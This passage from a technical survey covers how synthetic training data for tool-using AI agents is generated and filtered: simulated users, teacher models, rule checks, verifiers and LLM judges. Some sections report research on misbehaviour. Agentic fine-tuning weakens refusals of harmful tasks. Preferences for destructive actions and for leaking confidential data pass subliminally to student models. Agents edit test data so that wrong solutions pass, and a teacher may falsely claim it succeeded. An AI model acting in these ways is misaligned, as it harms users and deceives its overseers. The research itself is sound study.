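Simulated users also sound too much alike to represent everyone. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted results less accurately for the second group. At Nubank, seven experts read 100 unlabeled transcripts and correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

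A simulator can still be useful for comparing agents. Nubank's simulator ranked four versions of the company's agent in the same order as real customers' conversations did, except that it swapped the middle two. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent trained with a simulated user completed 27 of 50 tasks with a person and 29 with the simulator. The person's answers averaged 4 words and the simulator's 30, so brevity alone did little harm in that case.

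### Users who drift from their instructions

A simulator can also be unreliable. *τ²-Bench* (2025) reports errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. About 12% of the conversations in each domain had an error that made the task impossible, such as a request that contradicted the goal. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters failed to follow 137 of 500 workflows. In half of the faults, the simulator drifted from the workflow by skipping a step, taking steps out of order or switching to its fallback option too soon. A new method reduced the failures to 34.

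Studies disagree on whether simulated users make more mistakes than people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and blamed the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports the opposite on τ²-bench, where users caused 21% of failures when they were human and 34–94% when they were simulators based on a small Llama model. The choice of simulator probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks and the ways of assigning blame also differed.

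APIGen-MT counters drift by generating four candidate messages for each user turn. A model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instruction, and the pipeline sends the best. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this lowered the variance of GPT-4o's success rate over five trials from 11.1 to 2.6 and raised the average from 62.8% to 67.0%. Part of that rise may come from the selection making the simulated user even more cooperative, because the scoring prompt gives full marks for correct specific details and lower marks for replies like "I don't remember", which a real customer might well give.

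Making simulators more lifelike by prompting has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt describing the human habits they had found, and its realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more humanlike and others less so. Training seems more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic behavior, which raised their score on what appears to be the same index from 73.9 to 80.2.

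A student may also adapt to the simulator it trains with. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), one copy of Qwen3.5-4B was trained by RL with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four epochs (passes through the training tasks), each did better with its own user, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight epochs, this pattern had disappeared. The evidence is weak because there was only one training run for each copy and 34 test tasks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes a more direct test in which an assistant is trained with each simulator and then evaluated with people.

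### What a final-state check lets through

APIGen-MT's filter catches a simulated user's error only if the error changes the final database or the expected output. In Mara's task, it would catch or miss the common errors as follows.

| Simulated Mara's fault | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Asks the agent to cancel the lamp as well | Rejected if the agent complies |
| Ends the conversation before the cancellation | Rejected |
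| Never asks about the refund | Accepted if the agent mentions 85 euros anyway |
| Gives the item, the exception and her email address in her first message | Accepted |
| Stops the agent just before it cancels the wrong order | Accepted |
| Is always patient and polite | Accepted |

A filter can therefore catch drift more easily than leaked goals or excessive help, at least when the drift changes the outcome. Leaking the goal and helping the agent too much both make success more likely, so the check accepts trajectories in which the agent gets no practice in asking for information. *ARGUS* (2026) measured how often simulated users broke their instructions while the task still counted as a success. With a Qwen3-32B simulator, this false-positive rate reached 64.7%. Trajectory2Gym's test of what the agent could see doesn't help here, because an order number the customer volunteers is visible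 to the agent.

Rejection sampling can make the imbalance worse. Suppose half of the simulated customers are cooperative and half are difficult, and the agent succeeds with 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. Cooperative customers then appear in $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 62\%$ of the accepted trajectories. A pipeline could correct this by setting a quota for difficult customers and giving the teacher more attempts at their tasks.

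The check's result can also differ from the customer's judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' conversations with human participants, the participants rated 33% of the conversations that passed τ-bench's check as failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those that failed it as successes. Customers can't see the database, so some of them may have missed a real mistake. But the check accepts only one final state, so it can reject a conversation in which the agent solved the problem in another acceptable way.

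## The teacher model and what its student inherits

Checking the final state shows whether an attempt worked, but the student trains on every step the teacher took, so it can pick up the teacher's detours, mistakes and habits as well as its skill.

### From attempts to training examples

Developers often let the teacher try each task several times, which keeps more hard tasks in the data. If the teacher succeeds in 60% of attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one, a single attempt per task produces six easy successes for every hard one, given equal numbers of each. With eight attempts and one success kept per task, the pipeline keeps a trajectory for $1-0.4^8 \approx 99.9\%$ of the easy tasks and $1-0.9^8 \approx 57\%$ of the hard ones, a ratio of less than two to one. Keeping every success would bring the ratio back to six to one. Pipelines that keep only one success often use a judge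 to choose it.

The harness also shapes the data, because it sets the format of the calls and results. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tested Qwen3-8B before any further training. The model solved 5.3% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified in Terminus-2, a harness that gives it a computer terminal, and 13.2% of the full benchmark in the best harness they tried. The different sets of tasks probably don't explain the whole gap.

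Developers also decide whether to keep the teacher's reasoning. In Mara's trajectory, the note that the headphones haven't shipped explains why the agent may cancel them. Without that note, the student is trained only on the tool call. Raoof and colleagues trained their 32B students with reasoning and most of their 8B students without it, so their results at the two sizes are not directly comparable.

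### OpenThoughts-Agent

Raoof and colleagues' paper describes OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that publishes its data, pipeline and models. Its pipeline has six stages:

1. Collect or generate tasks.
2. Mix tasks from several sources.
3. Rewrite the tasks.
4. Filter the tasks.
5. Have a teacher attempt them.
6. Filter the trajectories.

The researchers ran more than 100 controlled experiments, changing one stage at a time. For each variant, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, and tested it three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the SWE-bench sample and TBLite, a set of 100 easier terminal tasks. The teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, except in experiments that compared teachers.

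They ranked the variants by an average of standardized scores,

$$\bar z_s = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3}\frac{x_{s,b}-\mu_b}{\sigma_b},$$

where $x_{s,b}$ is the score of variant $s$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation over all variants of that stage. This gives each benchmark equal weight, but the ranking can differ from that of the plain averages.

The source of the tasks mattered most. The table shows some of the 95 sources.

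| Rank | Source of the tasks | SWE-bench sample | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SWE-smith, synthetic software bugs | 32.3% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | Super User, people's computer questions | 13.3% | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| 3 | Tezos, people's questions about a cryptocurrency | 16.3% | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| 4 | IssueTasks, synthetic software issues | 24.0% | 16.4% | 6.7% |
| 77 | AgentInstruct | 5.0% | 13.2% | 3.4% |
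| 95 | AgentTuning's operating-system tasks | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| – | No further training | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Sources tended to help most on benchmarks that resembled them, so AgentInstruct's low rank is weak evidence of how well it teaches the other skills it was meant to teach. A mix of the top four sources gave more balanced results than SWE-smith alone.

Rewriting the tasks did not improve the average. Making them harder lowered the score on the SWE-bench sample from 20.7% to 10.7%, a drop far outside the margin of error, although Raoof and colleagues describe the differences as noise.

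Filtering the tasks helped more. Choosing the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses produced an average of 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for tasks chosen at random. Raoof and colleagues treat response length as a sign of difficulty. However, choosing the tasks with the shortest responses also raised the average, to 16.0%, so difficulty may not fully explain the gain.

### The strongest teacher made the weakest student

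GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on these benchmarks, but its student did worst on all three.

| Teacher | SWE-bench sample | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
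| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

Raoof and colleagues call GLM-4.7 the best teacher because it had the highest standardized score, but Kimi K2.5 had the highest plain average, and the top three are too close to separate. The result for GPT-5.3-Codex is much clearer, though the experiment doesn't show why it occurred. A strong model may solve a task in a few steps that a small student can't follow, or reveal little of its reasoning.

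A stronger teacher can still produce a better student. In the Simia experiment, the student trained on GPT-5's trajectories did much better on retail tasks than the one trained on o4-mini's. Developers therefore have to test a teacher by training a student on its data.

For the last stage, Raoof and colleagues compared three ways of filtering trajectories. Keeping only those with at least five turns gave an average of 19.9%, against 18.4% for removing attempts that ran out of time and 17.1% for removing the work of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Longer trajectories also contain more text to learn from, so they compared long trajectories with random ones using about 145 million tokens in each dataset. The 9,859 long trajectories still gave a better result than the 14,470 random ones (18.0% against 14.5%). However, long trajectories may come from harder tasks, so the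 filter may be selecting for task difficulty as well as behavior. None of the three filters checks whether the teacher finished the task.

### Scaling to 100,000 examples

Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between about 32,000 and 100,000 examples. Using eight sources instead of four made no reliable difference at the larger size, and using sixteen lowered all three scores.

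Raoof and colleagues therefore kept four sources and rewrote the questions in the smallest, turning 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 variants. Scores then kept rising up to 100,000 examples. Rewriting had not helped at 10,000 examples, so it may mainly help when a developer is running out of distinct tasks.

The final dataset raised Qwen3-32B's average on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the strongest earlier model with open training data and the same base, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples.

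| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 24.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL-Parity (function calls) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (health records) | 6.8% | 62.6% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 9.7% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
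| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 9.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Average | 22.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% |

The researchers did not use the last five benchmarks while designing the pipeline, which makes them a fairer test. The lead varies across benchmarks, though. Without BFCL-Parity, it would shrink from 3.9 points to less than 2, and Nemotron-Terminal is almost 15 points ahead on MedAgentBench.

The best task sources for SFT were not the best for RL. A collection of short Python problems with automatic tests ranked 85th of 95 sources for SFT but first of eight for RL. SWE-smith ranked first for SFT and sixth for RL, although the student in the RL experiments had already trained on SWE-smith tasks.

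### Mistakes inside successful trajectories

Suppose the teacher first calls `cancel_order(order_id="headphones")` and gets an error. It then lists Mara's orders and cancels O-5534. The trajectory passes the check because the final state is correct, even though it contains a bad call.

Discarding a trajectory because it contains a bad tool call also discards the example of how to recover from it. Keeping the whole trajectory teaches the recovery but also makes the student more likely to repeat the bad call. A third option is to keep the bad call in the context but mask it in the loss, as developers normally do with tool results. The student then learns what to do after the error without learning to make it. Trajectory2Gym's mask also covers calls that return an error.

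*SWE-Lego* (2026) applies this to agents that fix software. Its code searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the responses that caused them. It makes an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, because those are often the point of the step. Masking improved the student by just over 2 points. But the search misses mistakes that don't produce an error message. If the teacher cancelled Mara's lamp and then ordered it again, both calls would succeed and both would count toward the loss.

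Some pipelines deliberately collect recoveries that would be lost if they kept only successful first attempts. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyze satellite images, a model derives hints from failed attempts, and the teacher uses them to try again. The pipeline keeps successes that include an error and a recovery, removes the hints and masks the faulty actions. In *ReTerm* (2026), a teacher continues from the point where a terminal agent failed. Four filters, including one against repeating the same unsuccessful commands, leave about 10,000 recoveries.

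In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), training on recoveries from failure helped an agent more than training on additional clean successes. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an agent that operates desktop software, on 8,577 verified recoveries, and trained a control on the same number of tokens from successful attempts at the same workflows. When the agents took over from earlier failures, the recovery data raised the main recovery score from 19.9% to 35.2%, and the control data raised it to 23.6%. On tasks started from scratch, the model trained on recoveries solved 24.5% at least once in three tries, compared with 13.8% for the control.

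Running the tools for real produces such errors without extra effort. *ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) executed every call in a live operating-system workspace and kept the resulting failures. Training on its 23,132 trajectories raised Qwen3-8B from 19.3 to 37.7 on ClawEval, a test of tool-using agents, although the gain also reflects the tasks and simulated users. TOUCAN instead removed trajectories with failed tool responses.

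A model with a lower error rate doesn't always solve more tasks. After RL, the 8B student of Raoof and colleagues made 8.8 faulty calls per task, up from 5.9, and the share of its calls that were faulty rose from 31.6% to 35.8%. But it was also trying more things, and some of them worked, so on the SWE-bench sample it solved 18 tasks that it had failed before and failed only one that it had solved.

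### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A teacher that completes only harmless tasks can still leave its student less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary web-browsing or coding trajectories, then counted how many harmful tasks the models carried out and how many they refused.

| Model and type of task | Carried out, before → after | Refused, before → after |
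|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

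All the models carried out more harmful tasks after training, some because they refused less often and others because they gained skills, such as using a website, that harmful tasks also require. On web tasks, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused slightly more often than before but still carried out more harmful tasks, so greater skill must account for much of their increase.

Before fine-tuning, Llama's refusals on web tasks always began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning made the model more likely to open with words that start the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Automatically chosen openings restored many refusals with little loss of skill. Adding refusals to the training data might also help, much as ToolACE's student learned when not to call a tool from examples where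 no suitable tool was available.

### Habits that survive filtering

A student can also inherit a trait through data unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning that researchers first described outside tool use. A teacher instructed to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the effect depended on the number of added weights. It vanished when the researchers trained the full model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Before training,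 the model did so in 8.9%.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran a similar test with tool use. They trained a Llama 8B teacher on 150 tasks to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account instead of suspending it. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a related word, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest.

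On 100 ambiguous tasks, the biased student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across three training runs (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%). A control student, whose teacher had learned the same format with reversible actions, reached 6.9%, so the format explains part of the effect. When the agents could investigate before acting and their calls were executed, the biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The control students stayed close to the original model in this setting.

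The filter may have passed on part of the bias. It kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 plans but nearly all of the control teachers' plans, so the bias affected which tasks survived. A language model that audited the remaining plans removed only one of 1,200, and the effect persisted. Larger students inherited the bias even though the filter kept most of their data, so selection can't be the only cause. When a task explicitly prohibited destruction, the students mostly complied.

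*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of about 1,000 tool-use trajectories. In some, the agent harmed other users, for example by terminating another agent's process. The paper then tested the fine-tuned models in an unrelated scenario where an agent with a political goal could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Trials with a leak |
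|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, harmless from the start | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Even data that was harmless from the start more than doubled the leak rate, and the size of the increase depended on which model wrote the data. Dixit's own trajectories contained no reasoning between calls, which may have taught the student to act without thinking first. The evidence is narrow, because each rate comes from one prompt repeated 1,000 times. None of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

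Both tool-use experiments trained their students with LoRA. Given Nief and colleagues' result, it is uncertain whether full fine-tuning, which OpenThoughts-Agent used, would pass on the same habits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that the amount of training also matters. In its experiments, models trained to write insecure code learned the task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping early avoided most of the misbehavior. However, the training data was deliberately flawed and involved no tools.

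None of these experiments tests whether a student copies its teacher's shortcuts or false claims of success, but ordinary imitation could cause it to. If the teacher tells Mara that it has cancelled the headphones when the call failed, the student is trained to reproduce that sentence. A filter based on length would keep the trajectory, but a check of the shop's database would reject it because O-5534 would still be open.

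## Checks by rule and by execution

A check of the shop's database needs no judgement because code reads the orders and gets the same result every time. Most pipelines run several simpler checks first. Each example in the table passes the checks in the rows above it and fails the one in its own row.

| Check | What the code does | Attempt at Mara's task that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Reads the call as structured text | `cancel_order(order_id="O-5534"` with no closing bracket |
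| Existence | Looks for the tool among the specifications | `delete_order(order_id="O-5534")` |
| Arguments | Compares names, types and values with the specification | `cancel_order(order_id=5534)`, a number instead of text |
| Execution | Runs the call and looks for an error | `cancel_order(order_id="O-5543")`, an order that doesn't exist |
| Reference calls | Compares the calls with a known solution | `cancel_order(order_id="O-5521")`, the lamp |
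| Final state | Compares the stored facts with what the task requires | Cancelling the headphones and then the lamp |

The last attempt gets past the reference comparison only if the code merely looks for the required call and ignores any extra ones.

None of these checks covers what the agent tells Mara, so a verifier may also need the conversation. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, gives each verifier for τ²-bench the messages, along with the database as it was before and after the attempt.

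### APIGen

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) built *APIGen* on the fact that function calls, unlike most chat, can be tested by running them. They took ToolLLM's 16,464 APIs and removed those that had unusable documentation, took no parameters or failed a test call. This left 3,539 APIs, and adding 134 Python functions gave them 3,673 working APIs.

A language model receives a few of these APIs with some examples, and writes a user request and the calls that answer it. Some requests, such as one for the weather in two cities, need several calls, but no call depends on another's result. Each item then goes through three checks.

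1. **Format:** Code parses the item and removes it if a field is missing or if a call uses a function or argument that isn't in the specifications.
2. **Execution:** Code runs the calls and removes items that cause an error or time out.
3. **Meaning:** Another language model reads the request, the calls and their results. It rejects the item if, for example, the user asked for two things and the calls deal with only one.

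Items that pass all three checks join the pool of examples for later prompts. Liu, Hoang and colleagues aimed for 40,000 items from each of four generators, but the published figures for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000.

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 34.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 38.5% |
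| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 84.2% |

For the two weaker generators, execution removed more items than the other two checks together. Across all four generators, the judge in the third check rejected about one in five items whose calls had run without an error, because it considered the calls wrong. When Liu, Hoang and colleagues put the rejected items back into the training data, both students' scores fell, and the smaller student's fell more.

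The released dataset contains about 60,000 items from the two strongest generators. Three people inspected 600 of them and found faults in 28, such as a wrong argument value or an unnecessary call. At that rate, the full release would contain about 2,800 flawed items.

In June 2024, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on APIGen data ranked sixth on BFCL with 85.65%, ahead of GPT-4o at 82.94%. Its base model had scored 40.41%, though some of the gain may come from learning the output format. A student with about one billion parameters scored 74.41%, above GPT-3.5-Turbo at 63.88%.

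BFCL had no multi-turn tasks at the time, and APIGen produced no multi-turn data. This helps explain why the model trained on APIGen data had a low multi-turn score in ToolACE's comparison. That model also rarely refrained from calling a tool when none was suitable. Liu, Hoang and colleagues had made 8,000 examples of this situation for training their own models by removing a necessary tool or parameter, but ToolACE's sample of the data may not have included them.

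### The double test

When a task changes a database, the pipeline needs a verifier for that particular task, and the verifier can be wrong too. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe SynthAPI, a pipeline in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes applications as code. For each task, the model then writes an instruction, a verifier $v$, a starting state $s_0$ and a reference solution $\pi^*$, which is a short program that calls the tools. The pipeline keeps the task only if

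$$v(s_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(\mathrm{Run}(\pi^*, s_0)) = 1.$$

The verifier must return false on the starting state and true after the reference solution has run. The first condition removes tasks that need no work and verifiers that accept everything. The second removes tasks that the reference solution can't complete and verifiers that reject everything. *FACET* (2026) applies the same test to terminal tasks and also requires the environment to build and the reference solution to run without failing.

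In Mara's task, the reference solution could be the single call `cancel_order(order_id="O-5534")`. All three verifiers below would pass the double test.

| Condition that the verifier checks | Fault |
|---|---|
| O-5534 has the status "cancelled" | Accepts an agent that cancels both orders |
| Exactly one order is open | Accepts an agent that cancels the lamp instead |
| The database log contains exactly one operation | Rejects an agent that looks up the order first |

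The third fault is possible because SynthAPI logs reads as well as changes. The model that writes the reference solution has access to the whole database, so it can use the order number directly, while an agent has to find it. For the same reason, a successful reference solution doesn't prove that an agent could do the task, since the solution would work even if the shop had no tool for listing orders. The verifier and the solution can also reflect the same misunderstanding, as EnvFactory's code and tests can.

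Other projects try to make the test stricter. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) has the model write verifiers that also return false when the solution leaves out a key step. That helps with long tasks, but Mara's solution has only one step, and leaving it out leaves the starting state unchanged.

*HERA* (2026) would have a better chance of catching all three faults. Its rules for a task are in place before a separate solver attempts the task using only the instruction and the public tools. The pipeline then tests whether the verifier rejects wrong and incomplete outcomes. A database with both orders cancelled would expose the fault in the first verifier, and one with only the lamp cancelled would expose the fault in the second. The third verifier would reject the solver's successful attempt, because the solver had to look up the order. Testing with wrong outcomes still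 depends on a person or model thinking of the ones a faulty verifier would accept.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar point about terminal tasks, where an agent may find routes that the reference scripts don't follow. An agent might, for example, edit the test data so that an incorrect solution passes. The developers therefore reviewed real attempts and removed the tasks that a test agent had hacked.

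### SimSAT's yields

SimSAT has no database, so it can't run the double test and relies on rules and judges instead. Lee and colleagues report how many items remained after each stage. The agent wrote Python code in one run and made one call per step in the other.

| Stage | Python run | Share kept | One call per step | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks generated | 32,009 | – | 50,343 | – |
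| Tasks accepted | 10,509 | 32.8% | 15,220 | 30.2% |
| Attempts completed | 8,020 | 76.3% | 10,662 | 70.1% |
| Trajectories kept | 6,265 | 78.1% | 7,241 | 67.9% |

For the Python run, the overall yield is

$$0.328 \times 0.763 \times 0.781 \approx 0.196,$$

or about one trajectory for every five generated tasks. The other run kept about one in seven. "Completed" means only that the agent declared the task finished, whether or not it had done it correctly.

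Judges made about 90% of the rejections in the Python run, most of them before the teacher had attempted anything. In APIGen, format and execution checks accounted for two thirds of rejections. SimSAT's yield therefore depends much more on whether its judges are right than APIGen's does.

Some of its rules also remove attempts that may have been good. Across the two runs, 2,586 attempts ended because the agent called an application that the task's author had not planned for. If Mara's task were written only for the shop, this rule would discard a trajectory in which the agent checked her bank account for the refund.

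Another rule limits each attempt to 50 steps. It ended 2,055 attempts in the run with one call per step, but only one attempt in the Python run, where a loop can work through a long list in one step. The same limit can remove many repetitive tasks or almost none, depending on how the agent makes its calls.

### What filtering does to difficulty

Hard tasks fail more often, so a filter that keeps only successes should leave an easier dataset. In SimSAT, the share labelled "hard" barely changed, from 37% of accepted tasks to 38% of final trajectories, but a model assigned those labels before the tasks were attempted. The number of applications predicts much better whether a task produces a final trajectory. Across the two runs, about 68% of accepted tasks with one application produced one, compared with 36% of those with two applications and 22% of those with three, as calculated from the published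 shares.

Repeated attempts can preserve more hard tasks, but the number kept also depends on how many attempts must succeed. SimSAT makes one attempt per task. SynthAPI gives the teacher up to four attempts and keeps the first success. *CrossEnv* (2026) replays a reference solution, then keeps the task only if at least two of five independent attempts pass. If attempts are independent and the checks make no mistakes, the chance that a task survives is as follows:

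| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | At least one of four | At least two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 59.0% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 34.4% | 8.1% |

If equal numbers of tasks with 80% and 10% success rates were each attempted once and only the solved tasks were kept, the easier tasks would outnumber the harder ones by eight to one. SynthAPI's rule lowers this ratio to about three to one, while *CrossEnv*'s raises it to twelve to one.

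*CrossEnv*'s requirement of two successes does, however, give more assurance that the instruction, the tools and the verifier fit together. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates search tasks, points out that a task with no successful attempts could be either hard or broken. Very hard tasks are also of little use for GRPO, because if every attempt scores 0, none is above the group's mean and the student learns nothing from the task.

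Losing hard tasks is more serious for SFT, since even one correct trajectory for a hard task would be worth having. *SearchArt* also estimates difficulty from the success rate, and a developer could set quotas based on that estimate. Quotas don't help with a task that the teacher never solves, and someone has to check whether that task is broken.

### ToolLoop: repairing instead of discarding

In *ToolLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that discarding faulty items skews the data towards short requests, simple tools and overly explicit wording. Their three-stage pipeline, built at the phone maker vivo, tries to repair faults at each stage.

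1. Choose the functions that the agent should call.
2. Write a user request that requires exactly those functions.
3. Write the calls, with all their arguments.

After each stage, fixed rules and a language model check the output, and a parser checks the calls for syntax errors. If they find a fault, the generator receives its original prompt again, along with the faulty output and a description of the fault. It gets up to three retries per stage.

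ToolLoop makes only single-turn examples with independent calls, so it couldn't produce Mara's chain of three calls. But suppose it chose `cancel_order` twice and wrote the request "Please cancel order O-5534 and my lamp order." The second call needs an order number that the request doesn't contain. After feedback about the missing number, the next version might be "Please cancel orders O-5534 and O-5521."

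Of the 11,024 finished examples, 18.1% needed at least one retry at the request-writing stage, compared with 2.8% when choosing functions and 7.0% when writing the calls. ToolLoop abandoned only 280 items. A pipeline that discarded every item at its first fault would also have lost between 1,995 and 3,066 of the finished examples, depending on how many needed retries at more than one stage.

In a controlled comparison using the same verifier, repairing failed examples instead of discarding them raised a student model's score on BFCL's single-turn tests by almost four points. Both versions started with the same generation budget, so discarding presumably left fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether the repaired examples were the harder ones. Repair can even make an example easier, as it did with the request above, which now contains both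 order numbers.

Repeated attempts also give a fallible judge more chances to accept a faulty item. Like ToolACE, ToolLoop never runs the calls, so some might fail with the real tools.

### COVERT: making a checked task harder

Another way to get hard tasks through a filter is to check easy tasks and then make them harder. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pipeline called COVERT, which first generates simple examples with one tool, a clear request, a reference call and a correct final answer. Code checks their format and arguments, and a judge checks their meaning.

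COVERT then changes the request, the available tools or the tool's output. In one of its examples, the user requests Tesla's share price and the reference call is `get_stock_price` with the symbol TSLA. The table extends this example to all six kinds of change, with some invented details.

| Change | Example | How the pipeline checks the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Add misleading tools | A tool for company news appears in the list | Same call and answer |
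| Reword the request | The user describes Tesla without naming it | Same call and answer |
| Change the output format | The price arrives in a table | Same call and answer |
| Add noise to the output | The price is somewhere in a long system log | Same call and answer |
| Make the tool fail | The tool returns a connection error | Judge |
| Make the request faulty | The user doesn't say which company | Judge |

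The first four changes make the task harder without changing the correct call or answer, so code can still compare the attempt with the reference. If the tool fails, the original answer no longer applies, and the agent should report the problem instead of inventing a price. The judge then receives the reference call and the type of change, so it only has to decide whether the agent handled that problem properly.

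The exact comparison is reliable only if the change leaves the reference call as the only correct one. If an added tool also returns current share prices, an agent that calls it is right but earns no reward for correctness. A vague description could also fit several companies. COVERT's environment has a related limitation, because it returns the stored output for the reference call and a generic error for any incorrect call.

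After RL on these tasks, Qwen2.5-14B correctly avoided irrelevant tools in 81.2% of the BFCL cases that test this, up from 69.3%. Its multi-turn score didn't improve (15.6% before and 14.9% after), which fits the training data, since COVERT's tools don't keep a changing state. COVERT's judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, also hadn't yet been compared systematically with human ratings.

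## How reliable LLM judges and rubrics are as filters

Pipelines such as SimSAT and COVERT rely on a judge when code can't check whether an agent completed its task. Rejecting a good trajectory wastes the money spent on generating it, while accepting a bad one puts a mistake into the training data.

### What a judge sees

A judge can only find a fault if what it reads contains evidence of it. Some judges receive only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Others receive every tool call and result, and a few can also query the environment. The table shows which faults each kind of judge could detect in four bad attempts at Mara's task.

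| Fault | Request and reply | Whole trajectory | Trajectory and database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the headphones although they have shipped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also cancels the lamp, but doesn't mention it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises Mara a voucher that no tool issued | As a suspicion | Yes | Yes |
| Reports a cancellation that the shop's software failed to save | No | No | Yes |

SimSAT's judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the task and the whole trajectory. Its prompt lists nine requirements, including ones on the agent's use of documentation, the source of its argument values, and duplicated work. The judge answers yes or no three times, and the majority decides. SimSAT has no database, so no judge could check for the last fault in the table.

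### Writing and scoring a rubric

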